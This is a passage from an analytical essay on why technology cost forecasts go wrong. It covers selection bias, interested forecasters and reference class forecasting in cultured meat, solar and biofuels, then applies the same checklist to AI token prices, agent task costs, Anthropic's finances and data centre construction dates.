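The last explanation is selection, which can produce overruns even when estimates are unbiased. Flyvbjerg had argued that honest mistakes would average out to about zero, so a consistent overrun must have another cause. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this doesn't follow. Suppose 20 planned plants would each really cost $100 million. Estimators put ten of them at $80 million and ten at $120 million, so their average is right. Investors fund the ten that look cheap, and every plant they build runs 25% over its estimate. The overrun grows as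 investors become choosier, because a stricter test lets through only the largest underestimates. Journalists create the same bias when they quote only the earliest forecast launch date. If selection is the main cause, forecasts that nobody chose for their boldness should be about right on average, and so should the estimates a company makes after investors have picked it.

### Money as cause and effect

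The timing is evidence against a shortage of money as the main reason for the early misses. Most of the launch predictions that Dullaghan scored had already failed by January 2022, when investors were still funding the sector generously. Eat Just's cultured meat business alone had announced $170 million in May 2021 and another $97 million that September. Funding fell steeply only later, so the fall can't have caused launch dates to slip in 2018 or 2019.

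Friedrich could reply that the industry never had enough money. It had raised about $2.8 billion in total when Fassler wrote, whereas Yaman thinks success may take hundreds of billions. This is a good explanation of why cultured meat isn't cheap yet but a poor one of why the founders' dates were wrong, because they knew how much they had raised when they named them. The founders presented these dates as predictions, but they were scenarios that depended on money the companies had yet to raise.

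Missed targets can also drive investors away. Wood predicted in 2021 that the market would collapse once investors realised the story was based on hope. Funding did collapse, but interest rates also rose in 2022 and venture capital shrank in many other industries, so the fall doesn't prove him right. A better test would be whether companies in the sector that met their technical targets kept their investors longer, but outsiders can't run it because most of those targets are private.

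Friedrich has also cited investors' interest as evidence when it suited his case. In June 2021, Ricardo San Martin, who directs an alternative meat laboratory at Berkeley, asked him on a private call what GFI knew that academics didn't. By San Martin's account, Friedrich replied that meat companies, venture capital firms and the government of Singapore had all studied the technology and wanted to take part. If their interest was evidence that the technology worked, investors' later withdrawal should count as evidence against it. Neither is strong evidence, because some of those investors had presumably read GFI's own cost projections.

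Companies that failed after approval are the hardest cases for Friedrich to explain. Believer Meats closed within weeks of winning permission to sell. Late approval may still have hurt it, because a company waiting for permission pays staff and builders without any sales. But UPSIDE has been free to sell since 2023 and still supplies only a handful of restaurants, so approval was clearly not the only thing holding these companies back.

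Pasitka's and Parima's results suggest that some of the limits Wood and Humbird described were looser than the sceptics thought, but others remain untested. Neil Renninger, a chemical engineer who used to run Amyris, told The Counter that drug makers stop at about 25,000 litres because slow-growing animal cells in larger tanks would keep getting contaminated. Eat Just was planning 100,000-litre tanks at the time, and nobody has grown animal cells for food in a tank that size since.

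The causes were different outside cultured meat. Artemisinin made with biotechnology had to compete with cheaper farmed supplies, gene therapy had too few paying patients, and cellulosic ethanol producers had trouble with solids, so no one explanation covers all four technologies.

### Who paid for the model

Two of the main cost models for cultured meat gave very different answers, and the funders' interests don't easily explain the gap. GFI commissioned the more optimistic model, by Vergeer's team, and Open Philanthropy commissioned Humbird's. But Open Philanthropy was also one of GFI's biggest funders and wanted alternatives to factory farming to succeed. Humbird's result is more credible because it went against his funder's hopes. However, nine months after Humbird posted the study on an engineering archive on 28 December 2020, Open Philanthropy still hadn't mentioned the findings on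 its website.

Much of the gap comes from the two teams asking different questions. Vergeer's team worked out what would have to change for cultured meat to reach a competitive price, which is a legitimate exercise. GFI then announced that it could "be cost-competitive by 2030", which most readers would take as a prediction rather than a list of requirements.

The choice of inputs also mattered. The Counter found that Vergeer's team had based its price for amino acids largely on a powder listed on the trading site Alibaba for $400 a ton. When Fassler asked the seller whether it was suitable for drug making, she told him it was organic fertiliser. Elliot Swartz of GFI said that the companies supplying data would have spoken up if they had seen a problem. But those companies had little reason to look for one, because the price helped their case. A forecast can be biased without anyone lying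 if people check convenient numbers less carefully than inconvenient ones.

Humbird's estimate was also subject to such influence. GFI reviewed his draft and asked for many changes, some of which he rejected as bad engineering. His July 2020 version came to about $100 a kilogram, and he says he "gave a little more leeway" in everything before publishing $37. Many readers treat the published figure as the pessimistic one, though it is more than 60% below his earlier estimate.

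The *interested forecaster* error is relying on a forecast whose author gains if people believe it. The author's interest doesn't make the number false, and dismissing every company figure would throw away most of the data. Some sceptics have a stake too. Wood paid a former Pfizer colleague, Huw Hughes, to review GFI's model, and both men built their careers on the costly methods that cultured meat companies hoped to replace.

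A useful check is to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest. Josh Tetrick told The Counter that several large engineering problems remained, and that the reality was "if we don't, then we won't." His company had given earlier launch dates without such a warning, but he would be unlikely to tell a reporter this if he were trying to hide the risks. Justin Kolbeck of Wildtype said in 2021 that he doubted anyone would sell a cultured chicken burger at the price of ordinary chicken within five years. He was right, though his own company didn't make that product.

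### How much selection explains

Selection probably made the published record look worse than the field's real judgement, but it can't explain why a single company keeps missing its forecasts. The company Just, for example, missed two launch dates in a row. Investors had already chosen it before it named the second date, so if selection were the only cause, that date would have been as likely to be too late as too early. Similarly, the estimates that owners of the chemical plants made were too low on average, even after the detailed engineering.

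Swedish transport projects allow a cleaner test because planners keep records of them from the first plan onwards. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 of them, so its sample isn't limited to projects that survived. On average, estimates rose by 28% from early to late planning, but by only 7% between the go-ahead and completion. Most projects changed little, and a minority with enormous increases accounted for most of the average. Eliasson blames early commitment. The government rarely cancels a road or railway once it enters the national plan, so supporters have a reason to understate its cost beforehand and little reason to look for savings afterwards. Fassler describes much the same pattern in companies that built expensive plants before solving basic problems.

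The direction of the error seems to depend a good deal on who is forecasting, and forecasts by people with nothing to sell fit this pattern. Rethink Priorities recruited its 2022 panel for skill rather than boldness, and the panel's figures were far below those of the companies and consultancies. The published forecasts for solar power came mostly from research groups and agencies, and they were too cautious.

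The evidence suggests that the need to raise money and selection made the published dates too early. Technical difficulty then made the delays long for cultured meat and cellulosic ethanol. The shortage of capital that Friedrich describes matters most for the years since 2022, when it has kept companies from testing their modelled costs. It is harder to say how much of the founders' optimism was deliberate. Readers can correct a date without knowing this, but funders need to know, because honest optimists will welcome a better forecasting method and founders who exaggerated deliberately will avoid it.

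### Forecasts that change the outcome

In Friedrich's vicious cycle, a pessimistic forecast may frighten investors, and the research may then stop for lack of money, making the forecaster appear to have been right. Some investors in the field blame Humbird's study and the coverage of it for the sceptical mood that followed.

How serious this is depends on the kind of forecast. An estimate of how many plants companies will build by 2030, or how much meat they will sell, can help make itself true because the result depends on funding. An estimate of what a kilogram costs in a given plant, with given cells and ingredient prices, can't do this, because investors' opinions don't change how much amino acid a cell needs. Humbird's model is of this second kind. Companies could test its assumptions about cell density for far less than the price of a factory. Several did, and some reached higher densities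 than the model assumed.

Optimistic forecasts also change outcomes. In solar power, governments that expected costs to fall paid for early panels, and the extra production probably helped to bring costs down. Fassler argues that hype can do harm by drawing money away from projects that could cut emissions sooner and by damaging companies when they miss their deadlines. A forecaster can limit both effects by making the forecast conditional on funding, for example by estimating the cost per kilogram in 2032 once assuming the industry raises another $2 billion and once assuming it raises nothing.

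### Correcting an estimate with a reference class

Forecasters usually work from the details of their own project. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view. Kahneman once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

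Reference class forecasting makes that second question the starting point. Flyvbjerg describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one, large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find out how far the result differed from the forecast in each project, and put the differences in order.
3. Move the new forecast by an amount taken from that list, according to how much risk of an overrun is acceptable.

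In the British government's first version, half of rail projects ran more than 40% over budget, and a fifth ran more than 57% over. In 2004 consultants used these figures to check a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for risk, for a total of about £320 million. Adding 40% to the base gave £357 million, which the line had an even chance of exceeding, and adding 57% gave £400 million. In 2014 the city opened a shorter line that combined parts of two planned ones and cost about £776 million.

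The same method works for a cultured meat plant such as Gourmey's. The closest comparison with good data is Merrow and colleagues' sample of first chemical plants. Nobody has published a site or a detailed design for Gourmey's plant, so its cost estimate should be compared with those made during the research stage. Estimates at that stage averaged 49% of the final cost, with a range of 27% to 72% within one standard deviation. Plants with new process steps averaged 66% of planned output in the second half of their first year.

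Dividing Gourmey's €35 million investment by 0.49 gives about €71 million, and 66% of its planned 1,700 tonnes a year is about 1,120 tonnes. At Humbird's rates, capital, maintenance and insurance cost 23.6% of the investment each year. The table keeps all other costs at €2.10 a kilogram, which is what remains of Gourmey's figure after subtracting those three.

| | Company's figures | Corrected | Corrected, if the estimate was 72% or 27% of the true cost |
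|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | €35 million | €71 million | €49 million or €130 million |
| Yearly output | 1,700 tonnes | 1,120 tonnes | 1,120 tonnes |
| Plant cost per kg | €4.90 | €15 | €10 or €27 |
| Other costs per kg | €2.10 | €2.10 | €2.10 |
| Total per kg | €7 | About €17 | About €12 or €29 |

The €17 is a correction for a first plant in its early months, and it rests on only seven early estimates, none of them for food. It is also not an average. Suppose half of all estimates were 27% of the true cost and half were 72%. They would average about 50%, which suggests that costs double, but actual costs would average about 2.5 times the estimates because the largest underestimates raise that average more. Merrow and colleagues measured estimates as a share of final cost partly to keep a few such cases from dominating their statistics. An investor with a single plant should therefore budget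 more than €71 million.

Reference class forecasting has done well in most tests on buildings and transport. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found that the method mostly improved forecasts, for example in 420 Turkish building projects. It helped road planners in Iceland little, because their estimates were already close. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that Britain beat its target for finishing projects within budget by 12% after adopting the method. The United States, which had not adopted it, fell 17% short, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

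### When the method misleads

Choosing the reference class takes judgement, and a forecaster with a stake in the project can choose one that makes it look good. A broad class includes many projects that differ a lot, while a narrow one has too few to support a firm conclusion. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner compiled mean cost overruns for 25 types of project, which range from 1% for solar power plants to 238% for nuclear waste storage. An analyst who puts a new factory in the wrong class can therefore misjudge its cost by a factor of three.

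Correcting forecasts can also stop good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 57 World Bank-financed dams. Reference class forecasts would have prevented some that lost money, but would also have rejected some that paid off, and the overall economic result would have been no better. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that raising every estimate by the same percentage leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, so an investor with a fixed number to fund picks the same ones. The total budget becomes more realistic, but the correction doesn't show which plant will fail badly.

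Solar power is the clearest case where adding a margin for optimism would have made a forecast worse. According to Naam (2020), in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap*, the price of solar in 2020 was less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, had forecast in 2010. It was also less than half of what Naam himself had forecast in 2011, and his forecast had been among the most optimistic. Adding 40% to the IEA's figure would have given a forecast more than five and a half times the actual price.

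The mistake there would have been to choose the reference class by industry. Solar panels belong with other small, standard factory products, not with large power stations. Way and colleagues also took an outside view when they tested their method on past costs, but they used a better class. The right class is easier to see afterwards, though. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (2021) notes that forecasters expected too large a fall in the cost of nuclear power and too small a fall for offshore wind, so no single correction for "energy" would have fixed both. Flyvbjerg himself says that a class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology. In such cases it is safer to correct the cost of the first factory using past plants, and to correct the later fall in unit cost separately, using past products of the same kind.

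### The checklist

The table rephrases the eight errors as questions and shows where each did the most damage. The placings are judgements. "Decisive" means the error accounts for much of the gap between forecast and result, or between a claimed cost cut and a real one. "Absent" includes cases where forecasters were too cautious. Cultured meat doesn't appear under assumed demand because too little has been available to show how many people would buy it.

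| Error | Question to ask | Decisive | Minor | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario read as prediction | What has to be true first, and how likely did the author say it was? | Cultured meat, cellulosic ethanol | Gene therapy | DNA sequencing |
| Combined optimistic inputs | How many favourable values must hold together, and what is the cost if one fails? | Cultured meat | Cellulosic ethanol | Artemisinin |
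| Changed unit or product | Do both figures cover the same product, amount, currency and year? | Cultured meat, proteins from microbes | DNA sequencing, gene therapy, cellulosic ethanol | Artemisinin |
| Mature-plant assumption | Has anyone built this plant before, and how much did it produce? | Cellulosic ethanol, probably cultured meat | Gene therapy | DNA sequencing |
| Prototype baseline | What did the starting figure measure, and how many units had anyone made? | Cultured meat, proteins from microbes | Gene therapy | Cellulosic ethanol |
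| Cost taken for price | Is this what the maker spends or what the buyer pays? | Gene therapy | Cultured meat, DNA sequencing | Solar power |
| Assumed demand | Who will buy this much at this price, and what could they buy instead? | Gene therapy, artemisinin | Cellulosic ethanol, DNA sequencing | Solar power |
| Interested forecaster | Who gains if people believe this, and what does the author lose if it is wrong? | Cultured meat | Cellulosic ethanol, gene therapy | Solar power |

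## Apply the checklist to AI: what a completed task costs

AI cost forecasts are easier to check than those for cultured meat because developers already sell AI in bulk and publish their prices. They charge by the token, or word fragment. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) describe the token as the unit behind most usage-based sales at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

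*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, a page by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Input is everything the model reads, and output is everything it writes, including reasoning that the customer never sees. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien describes paying for 4,749 output tokens to get a style review of about 300 tokens.

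Agents make the cost of a task harder to predict. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, and at each step it reads the whole record so far. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. A run of 50 steps then reads 2.55 million tokens, which costs $10.20 at Opus prices, and a run of 100 steps reads 10.1 million, which costs $40.40. Developers reduce these costs by storing text the model has already read. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store it and 95% less than the normal price to reread it, which brings the two runs down to about $1 and $3. Doubling the number of steps still roughly triples the cost, not counting output.

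The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and most forecasts of cheap AI cover only the price per token.

### Three forecasts of cheap AI

In February 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. That June he predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that the cost of intelligence would eventually come close to the cost of electricity. On 1 December 2026 Peter DeSantis of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, presented a new model, Ergo, priced at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. He said the price was not a promotion and would last "until we find a way to reduce your AI cost even further" (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*).

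Of these, only the tenfold rule has a rate and a period, so readers can check only that one. The electricity forecast has no unit or date, and DeSantis gave no figure for later prices.

Altman's own example of the rule compares different products. He wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o launched at $5 and $15, a four- to sixfold drop. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model that launched at 15 cents and 60 cents.

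### The price of a fixed level of ability

To avoid this problem, analysts choose a test score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching the score of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a broad multiple-choice exam. The price fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The report gives the period as about 18 months, but it is 23, which lowers the yearly rate from about 43-fold to 19-fold. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI did the same for several tests and scores. It found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest falls covered short periods, so they are the least safe to extrapolate.

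Prices since then have roughly fit Altman's rule, and few forecasts for cultured meat came this close. In August 2025 Anthropic sold its best model, Claude Opus 4.1, for $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Sixteen months later Ergo costs $1 and $3, and Amazon (2026) reports that it passes 65.4% of a set of private software tasks, against 40.8% for Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.1. Ability at least equal to Opus 4.1's therefore became 15 times cheaper for input and 25 times cheaper for output, or about 8 to 11 times cheaper per year. The scores are Amazon's own, but the gap is wide enough to allow for some bias.

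### Spending per task at the frontier

Customers who want the best available result pay for more tokens. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the leading models on a mix of coding, science and office tasks. Among the ten highest scorers, the average cost ranged from $0.96 to $13.04 a task. Moving Opus 5.5 from its lowest effort setting to its highest raised its score from 35 to 58 and its cost from $0.98 to $10.04 a task.

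The choice of tasks matters nearly as much. On the previous version of the same index, Opus 5.5 at its highest setting cost $5.98 a task. On the newer version, which has harder tasks, the same model at the same token prices cost 68% more. A chart that joined the two figures would show AI getting more expensive even though only the test had changed.

One month's figures can't show how costs change over time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. That horizon had grown exponentially for years, and Ord asked whether the cost per hour of human work replaced had grown too.

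Ord used a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the money spent on each task. At their cheapest points, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), while a human engineer cost $120. The models cost far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full 90-minute horizon, where it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and forecast that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

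He acknowledged that much of the upward slope comes from o3 and GPT-5, whose prices METR had estimated from those of o1, an unusually expensive model.

If we price METR's runs one at a time, however, successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share has not risen from one model to the next. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10. The gap comes from the way METR calculates a horizon. To reach its full horizon, a model must succeed on some tasks much longer than that horizon, and the budget has to cover those tasks. Ord divided a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of about an hour and a half.

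This seems to be the better measure of what a company would pay for the AI, and the falling share of o1-style pricing further weakens Ord's trend. But the 3% leaves out human work. Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours, or $240. An AI attempt at 3% of that costs $7.20. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, a success takes two attempts on average, or $14.40. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each attempt, checking adds $40. The total is about $54, or 23% of the human cost, and nearly three quarters of it is checking. Even if tokens were free, the total would be 17% of the human cost.

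### Ergo at a tenth of the cost

*Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports AWS's claim that Ergo completed tasks about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost. The cost comparison is based on Amazon's own coding test, where Ergo averaged $1.41 per task, which implies about $14 for Opus.

Token prices alone don't explain a tenfold gap. Opus costs four times as much as Ergo for input and almost seven times as much for output, so Opus must also have used more tokens per task or incurred more storage charges. The ratio also depends on the job. Bien ran both models on the same podcast transcript and paid $1.04 for Opus and between $0.21 and $0.35 for Ergo, so Opus cost three to five times as much. Opus also returned 32 verified links against Ergo's 20, so it cost only two or three times as much per link.

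Ergo passed 65.4% of Amazon's tasks and Opus 85.3%. Whether the cheaper model saves money depends on what a failure costs. Call the cost of an Opus attempt c, and the cost of finding and fixing a failure H. The average cost per task is then

> Ergo: 0.1c + 0.346H
>
> Opus: c + 0.147H

Ergo is cheaper when 0.199H is less than 0.9c, that is, when H is below about 4.5c. With c at $14.10, that limit is $64, or about half an hour of an engineer's time at $120 an hour.

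| Cost of finding and fixing a failure | Ergo, per task | Opus 5.5, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.41 | $14.10 |
| $30 (15 minutes) | $11.79 | $18.51 |
| $64 (32 minutes) | $23.55 | $23.51 |
| $120 (one hour) | $42.93 | $31.74 |
| $240 (two hours) | $84.45 | $49.38 |

The calculation treats $1.41 as the cost of one attempt, but Amazon doesn't specify whether it is. If it is the cost of one passed task instead, the limit falls to about $56. The cost of checking correct work doesn't affect the limit, because the buyer pays it with either model, but it does make the saving a smaller share of the bill.

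The limit also depends on the kind of work. On Amazon's longest tasks, Ergo passed 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. If Ergo still cost a tenth as much per attempt, it would be the better buy only if a failure cost less than 2.3 times the price of an Opus attempt. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo passed slightly more than Opus, so the cheaper model is the better buy whatever a failure costs.

A company with reliable automatic tests can do better than either model alone by giving every task to Ergo and passing only the failures to Opus. The average cost is $1.41 plus 34.6% of $14.10, or $6.29. This solves at least as many tasks as Opus alone, because Opus still gets every task that Ergo fails. The saving disappears if a person has to find the failures, and finding them is the hard part in work such as legal review, where no test can confirm that an answer is right.

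### Whether prices cover costs

A low price can last only if the developer can afford it. Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess whether the largest developers could, because none had published financial accounts. The best public evidence is now Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 2 November before selling shares to the public.

The table uses the filing's figures as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, ratios of revenue to computing expense from the research firm Sacra, and growth rates from Strauss and O'Reilly. The computing figures are calculated from those ratios and growth rates.

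| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | As a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | –$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | –$0.6 billion |

In every quarter, customers paid Anthropic more than its computing bill, which covers more than answering their requests. After all other expenses, the company came close to breaking even. Its third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. So its prices don't appear to be a subsidy that must soon end, though they leave little profit while the company spends so much on growth.

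Higher costs affected Anthropic's third quarter more than price cuts did. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, or 3.5%. About half of the computing bill, $5 billion, went to capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice for much more than it pays under long contracts. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline, because it orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it whether or not customers use it. The invented plant at the start also paid for unused capacity when it ran at half output. In the third quarter, however, Anthropic had ordered too little capacity and had to pay extra for the rest.

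Published margins for Anthropic vary widely because each subtracts different costs. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated before the filing that gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher figure, but computing took at least 48% of revenue in each quarter of 2026, so an 85% margin must leave out most of the computing bill. Nolan puts the adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donations, at 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third.

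Profit forecasts have the same weakness. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that makes its own estimates of AI companies' finances, forecast that Anthropic would earn a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, but the forecast would have been right without the donation charge.

Nobody outside Anthropic can work out its cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that its filing omits the number of tokens sold and the revenue and cost per token, whereas US oil producers must report their output, average price and average cost per barrel. Anthropic is also moving from renting computing services to leasing equipment, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. It will spread the cost of that equipment over several years, so its later profits won't be directly comparable with those of 2026.

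### Models of automation

Economists have built techno-economic models of automation much like those for cultured meat. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues, estimates which tasks would be cheaper to automate with computer vision, software that interprets images. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain the system. Across the US economy, the tasks worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do.

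The result depends on who pays the fixed cost. A bakery that commissions its own vision system has to recover the whole cost from savings on the labor of five bakers. A company that rents a language model pays per token, and the developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers. A bakery that rented a model would pay only for usage, setup and checking the output.

The economist Daron Acemoglu nonetheless used the 23% for AI in general in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied it by an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, got 4.6%, and concluded that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He was applying a figure for vision systems to other kinds of AI, and using the costs at one moment for a whole decade. Svanberg's team had calculated that if the cost of vision systems halved every year, machines would have the advantage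 in half of the vision tasks by 2026.

Later models deal with agents, and they replace the cost of building a system with the cost of its failures. A common version assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, so its success rate halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, the half-life. The average cost of one success is then

> (AI cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) × 2^(task length ÷ half-life)

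Suppose the half-life is two hours, about right for a leading model of mid-2025. Suppose also that each AI attempt costs $4 per hour the task would take a person, plus $30 for checking, and that a person costs $120 an hour. A two-hour task takes two attempts on average and costs $76 with AI, against $240 for a person. An eight-hour task takes 16 attempts on average and costs $992, against $960 for a person, so AI stops being cheaper just before eight hours.

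If tokens became free, the limit would rise only to about 11 hours. If the half-life doubled to four hours, the limit would rise to between 17 and 18. Under this model, then, cheaper tokens matter much less than more reliable agents. The horizons of leading agents have lengthened a lot since 2025. The model is also too pessimistic about long tasks. A manager can divide an eight-hour job into four parts and check each one, so that a mistake wastes two hours of work rather than eight.

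### The cost of a whole project

The AI bill is also only part of a project's cost. Suppose a software company uses AI agents to rewrite a large program, producing 800,000 lines of code in three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, does most of the work. The AI bill is $120,000, and the engineer thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two without AI.

The AI bill is about 15 cents a line. At $120 an hour, three and a half months of one engineer's time cost about $73,000, bringing the total to $193,000. If colleagues contribute as much as two more full-time engineers, the total is about $340,000. Five engineers working for one to two years instead would cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million. On those assumptions, the agents make the rewrite four to seven times cheaper, or up to 13 times if the colleagues do very little.

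The engineer who runs the rewrite has to guess how long a team would have taken, because no team does the same job for comparison, and may want the agents to look good. But people usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, as Kahneman's curriculum team did, so the estimate of a year or two may well be too short. A rewrite is also a favourable case, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do and engineers can compare the two automatically. The saving would probably be smaller on a new product whose users haven't yet decided what they want.

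### Which errors apply

*Changed unit or product* applies, and it is the most serious problem. Token prices have fallen about as fast as Altman expected, but customers buy finished work, where the savings are smaller and vary widely. Comparing a token-price forecast with a wage requires at least the number of tokens per task, the success rate and the cost of checking the work.

*Combined optimistic inputs* also applies. AWS offers a turbo mode in which Ergo writes 2,200 tokens a second, more than five times its standard speed, but The Rundown AI notes that the company hasn't announced a price for it. Quoting that speed with the $3 price combines a speed and a price that customers can't yet get together. Quoting Opus 5.5's top score with its $0.98 cost per task is a similar mistake, because reaching that score costs ten times as much.

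*Scenario read as prediction* applies to both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. Optimists quote the cost of successful runs as if checking them were free, while Acemoglu used a calculation based on costs at one moment as a ten-year forecast.

The *prototype baseline* check casts more doubt on forecasts of rising AI costs than on forecasts of falling ones. The early price of GPT-3.5 is a fair starting point because customers bought it in quantity at that price. But Ord's rising trend relies on the first reasoning models, which were expensive, and he extended a rise measured from them much as Mosa Meat's admirers extend a fall measured from a €250,000 burger.

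Anyone who reads falling token prices as falling unit costs is making the *cost taken for price* mistake, because no large developer has published its cost per token. The mistake has done less harm in AI than in gene therapy. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its computing bill, so subsidies are unlikely to explain most of the fall in prices, though one company's accounts don't show whether the same is true of its rivals.

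## Apply the checklist to AI: building capacity and reaching users

The price of a token doesn't show how much computing capacity companies will build or how many people will use it. Forecasts of both are very large, and most come from people with money at stake:

- **Capacity.** In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres. gentic.news gives the target as 10 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2029. One gigawatt supplies about a million US homes. The partners needed lenders, land and power contracts, so they gained if people believed them.
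- **Revenue.** In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI's revenue would grow to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He was defending about $1.4 trillion of spending commitments. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic was aiming for $20 billion to $26 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026.
- **Adoption.** In October 2023 Gartner, which advises companies on buying technology, forecast that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026.

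### Data centres against their dates

Epoch AI keeps the best outside record of data centre construction, which it compiles by counting cooling units on satellite images and comparing them with permits and company filings. It doesn't build data centres, but it does sell research and advice. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named five US sites that would probably pass 1 GW during 2026.

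Those forecasts were for facility power, which includes cooling. Epoch AI's 2026 figures are for IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the usual multipliers for converting IT power to facility power, about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and 1.4 for most others. These multipliers make it possible to score three of the five sites.

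| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power, with date | Facility power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 910 MW, about 23 March | 1.09 GW | About two months late |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | February 2026 | 490 MW on 6 April; 946 MW on 15 June | 0.69 GW; 1.32 GW | Two to four months late |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 618 MW on 10 September; 824 MW on 1 November | 0.87 GW; 1.15 GW | Three to four months late |

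The delays are short compared with those of cultured meat, but the forecasts were also short-range. New Carlisle was forecast to take less than three more months and took more than four and a half. Epoch AI based its dates partly on timelines in permit applications, so its forecasts may reflect some of the builders' optimism.

The estimates are rough, since about a fifth of Epoch AI's IT power figures are off by more than a factor of 1.4. The evidence for a delay is strongest at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes an Oracle executive telling investors on 10 September that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. The November figure is less certain, because Epoch AI assumed that the last two buildings would take as long to finish as an earlier one.

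The sites came closer to their planned size than to their planned dates. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power comes to about 1.15 GW for the whole facility, close to the 1.2 GW that gentic.news lists. In 2026, Colossus 2 was supposed to reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at 1.11 million in June and forecasts the next increase for February 2027. Epoch AI had forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be complete by September 2027, but now expects the second quarter of 2028.

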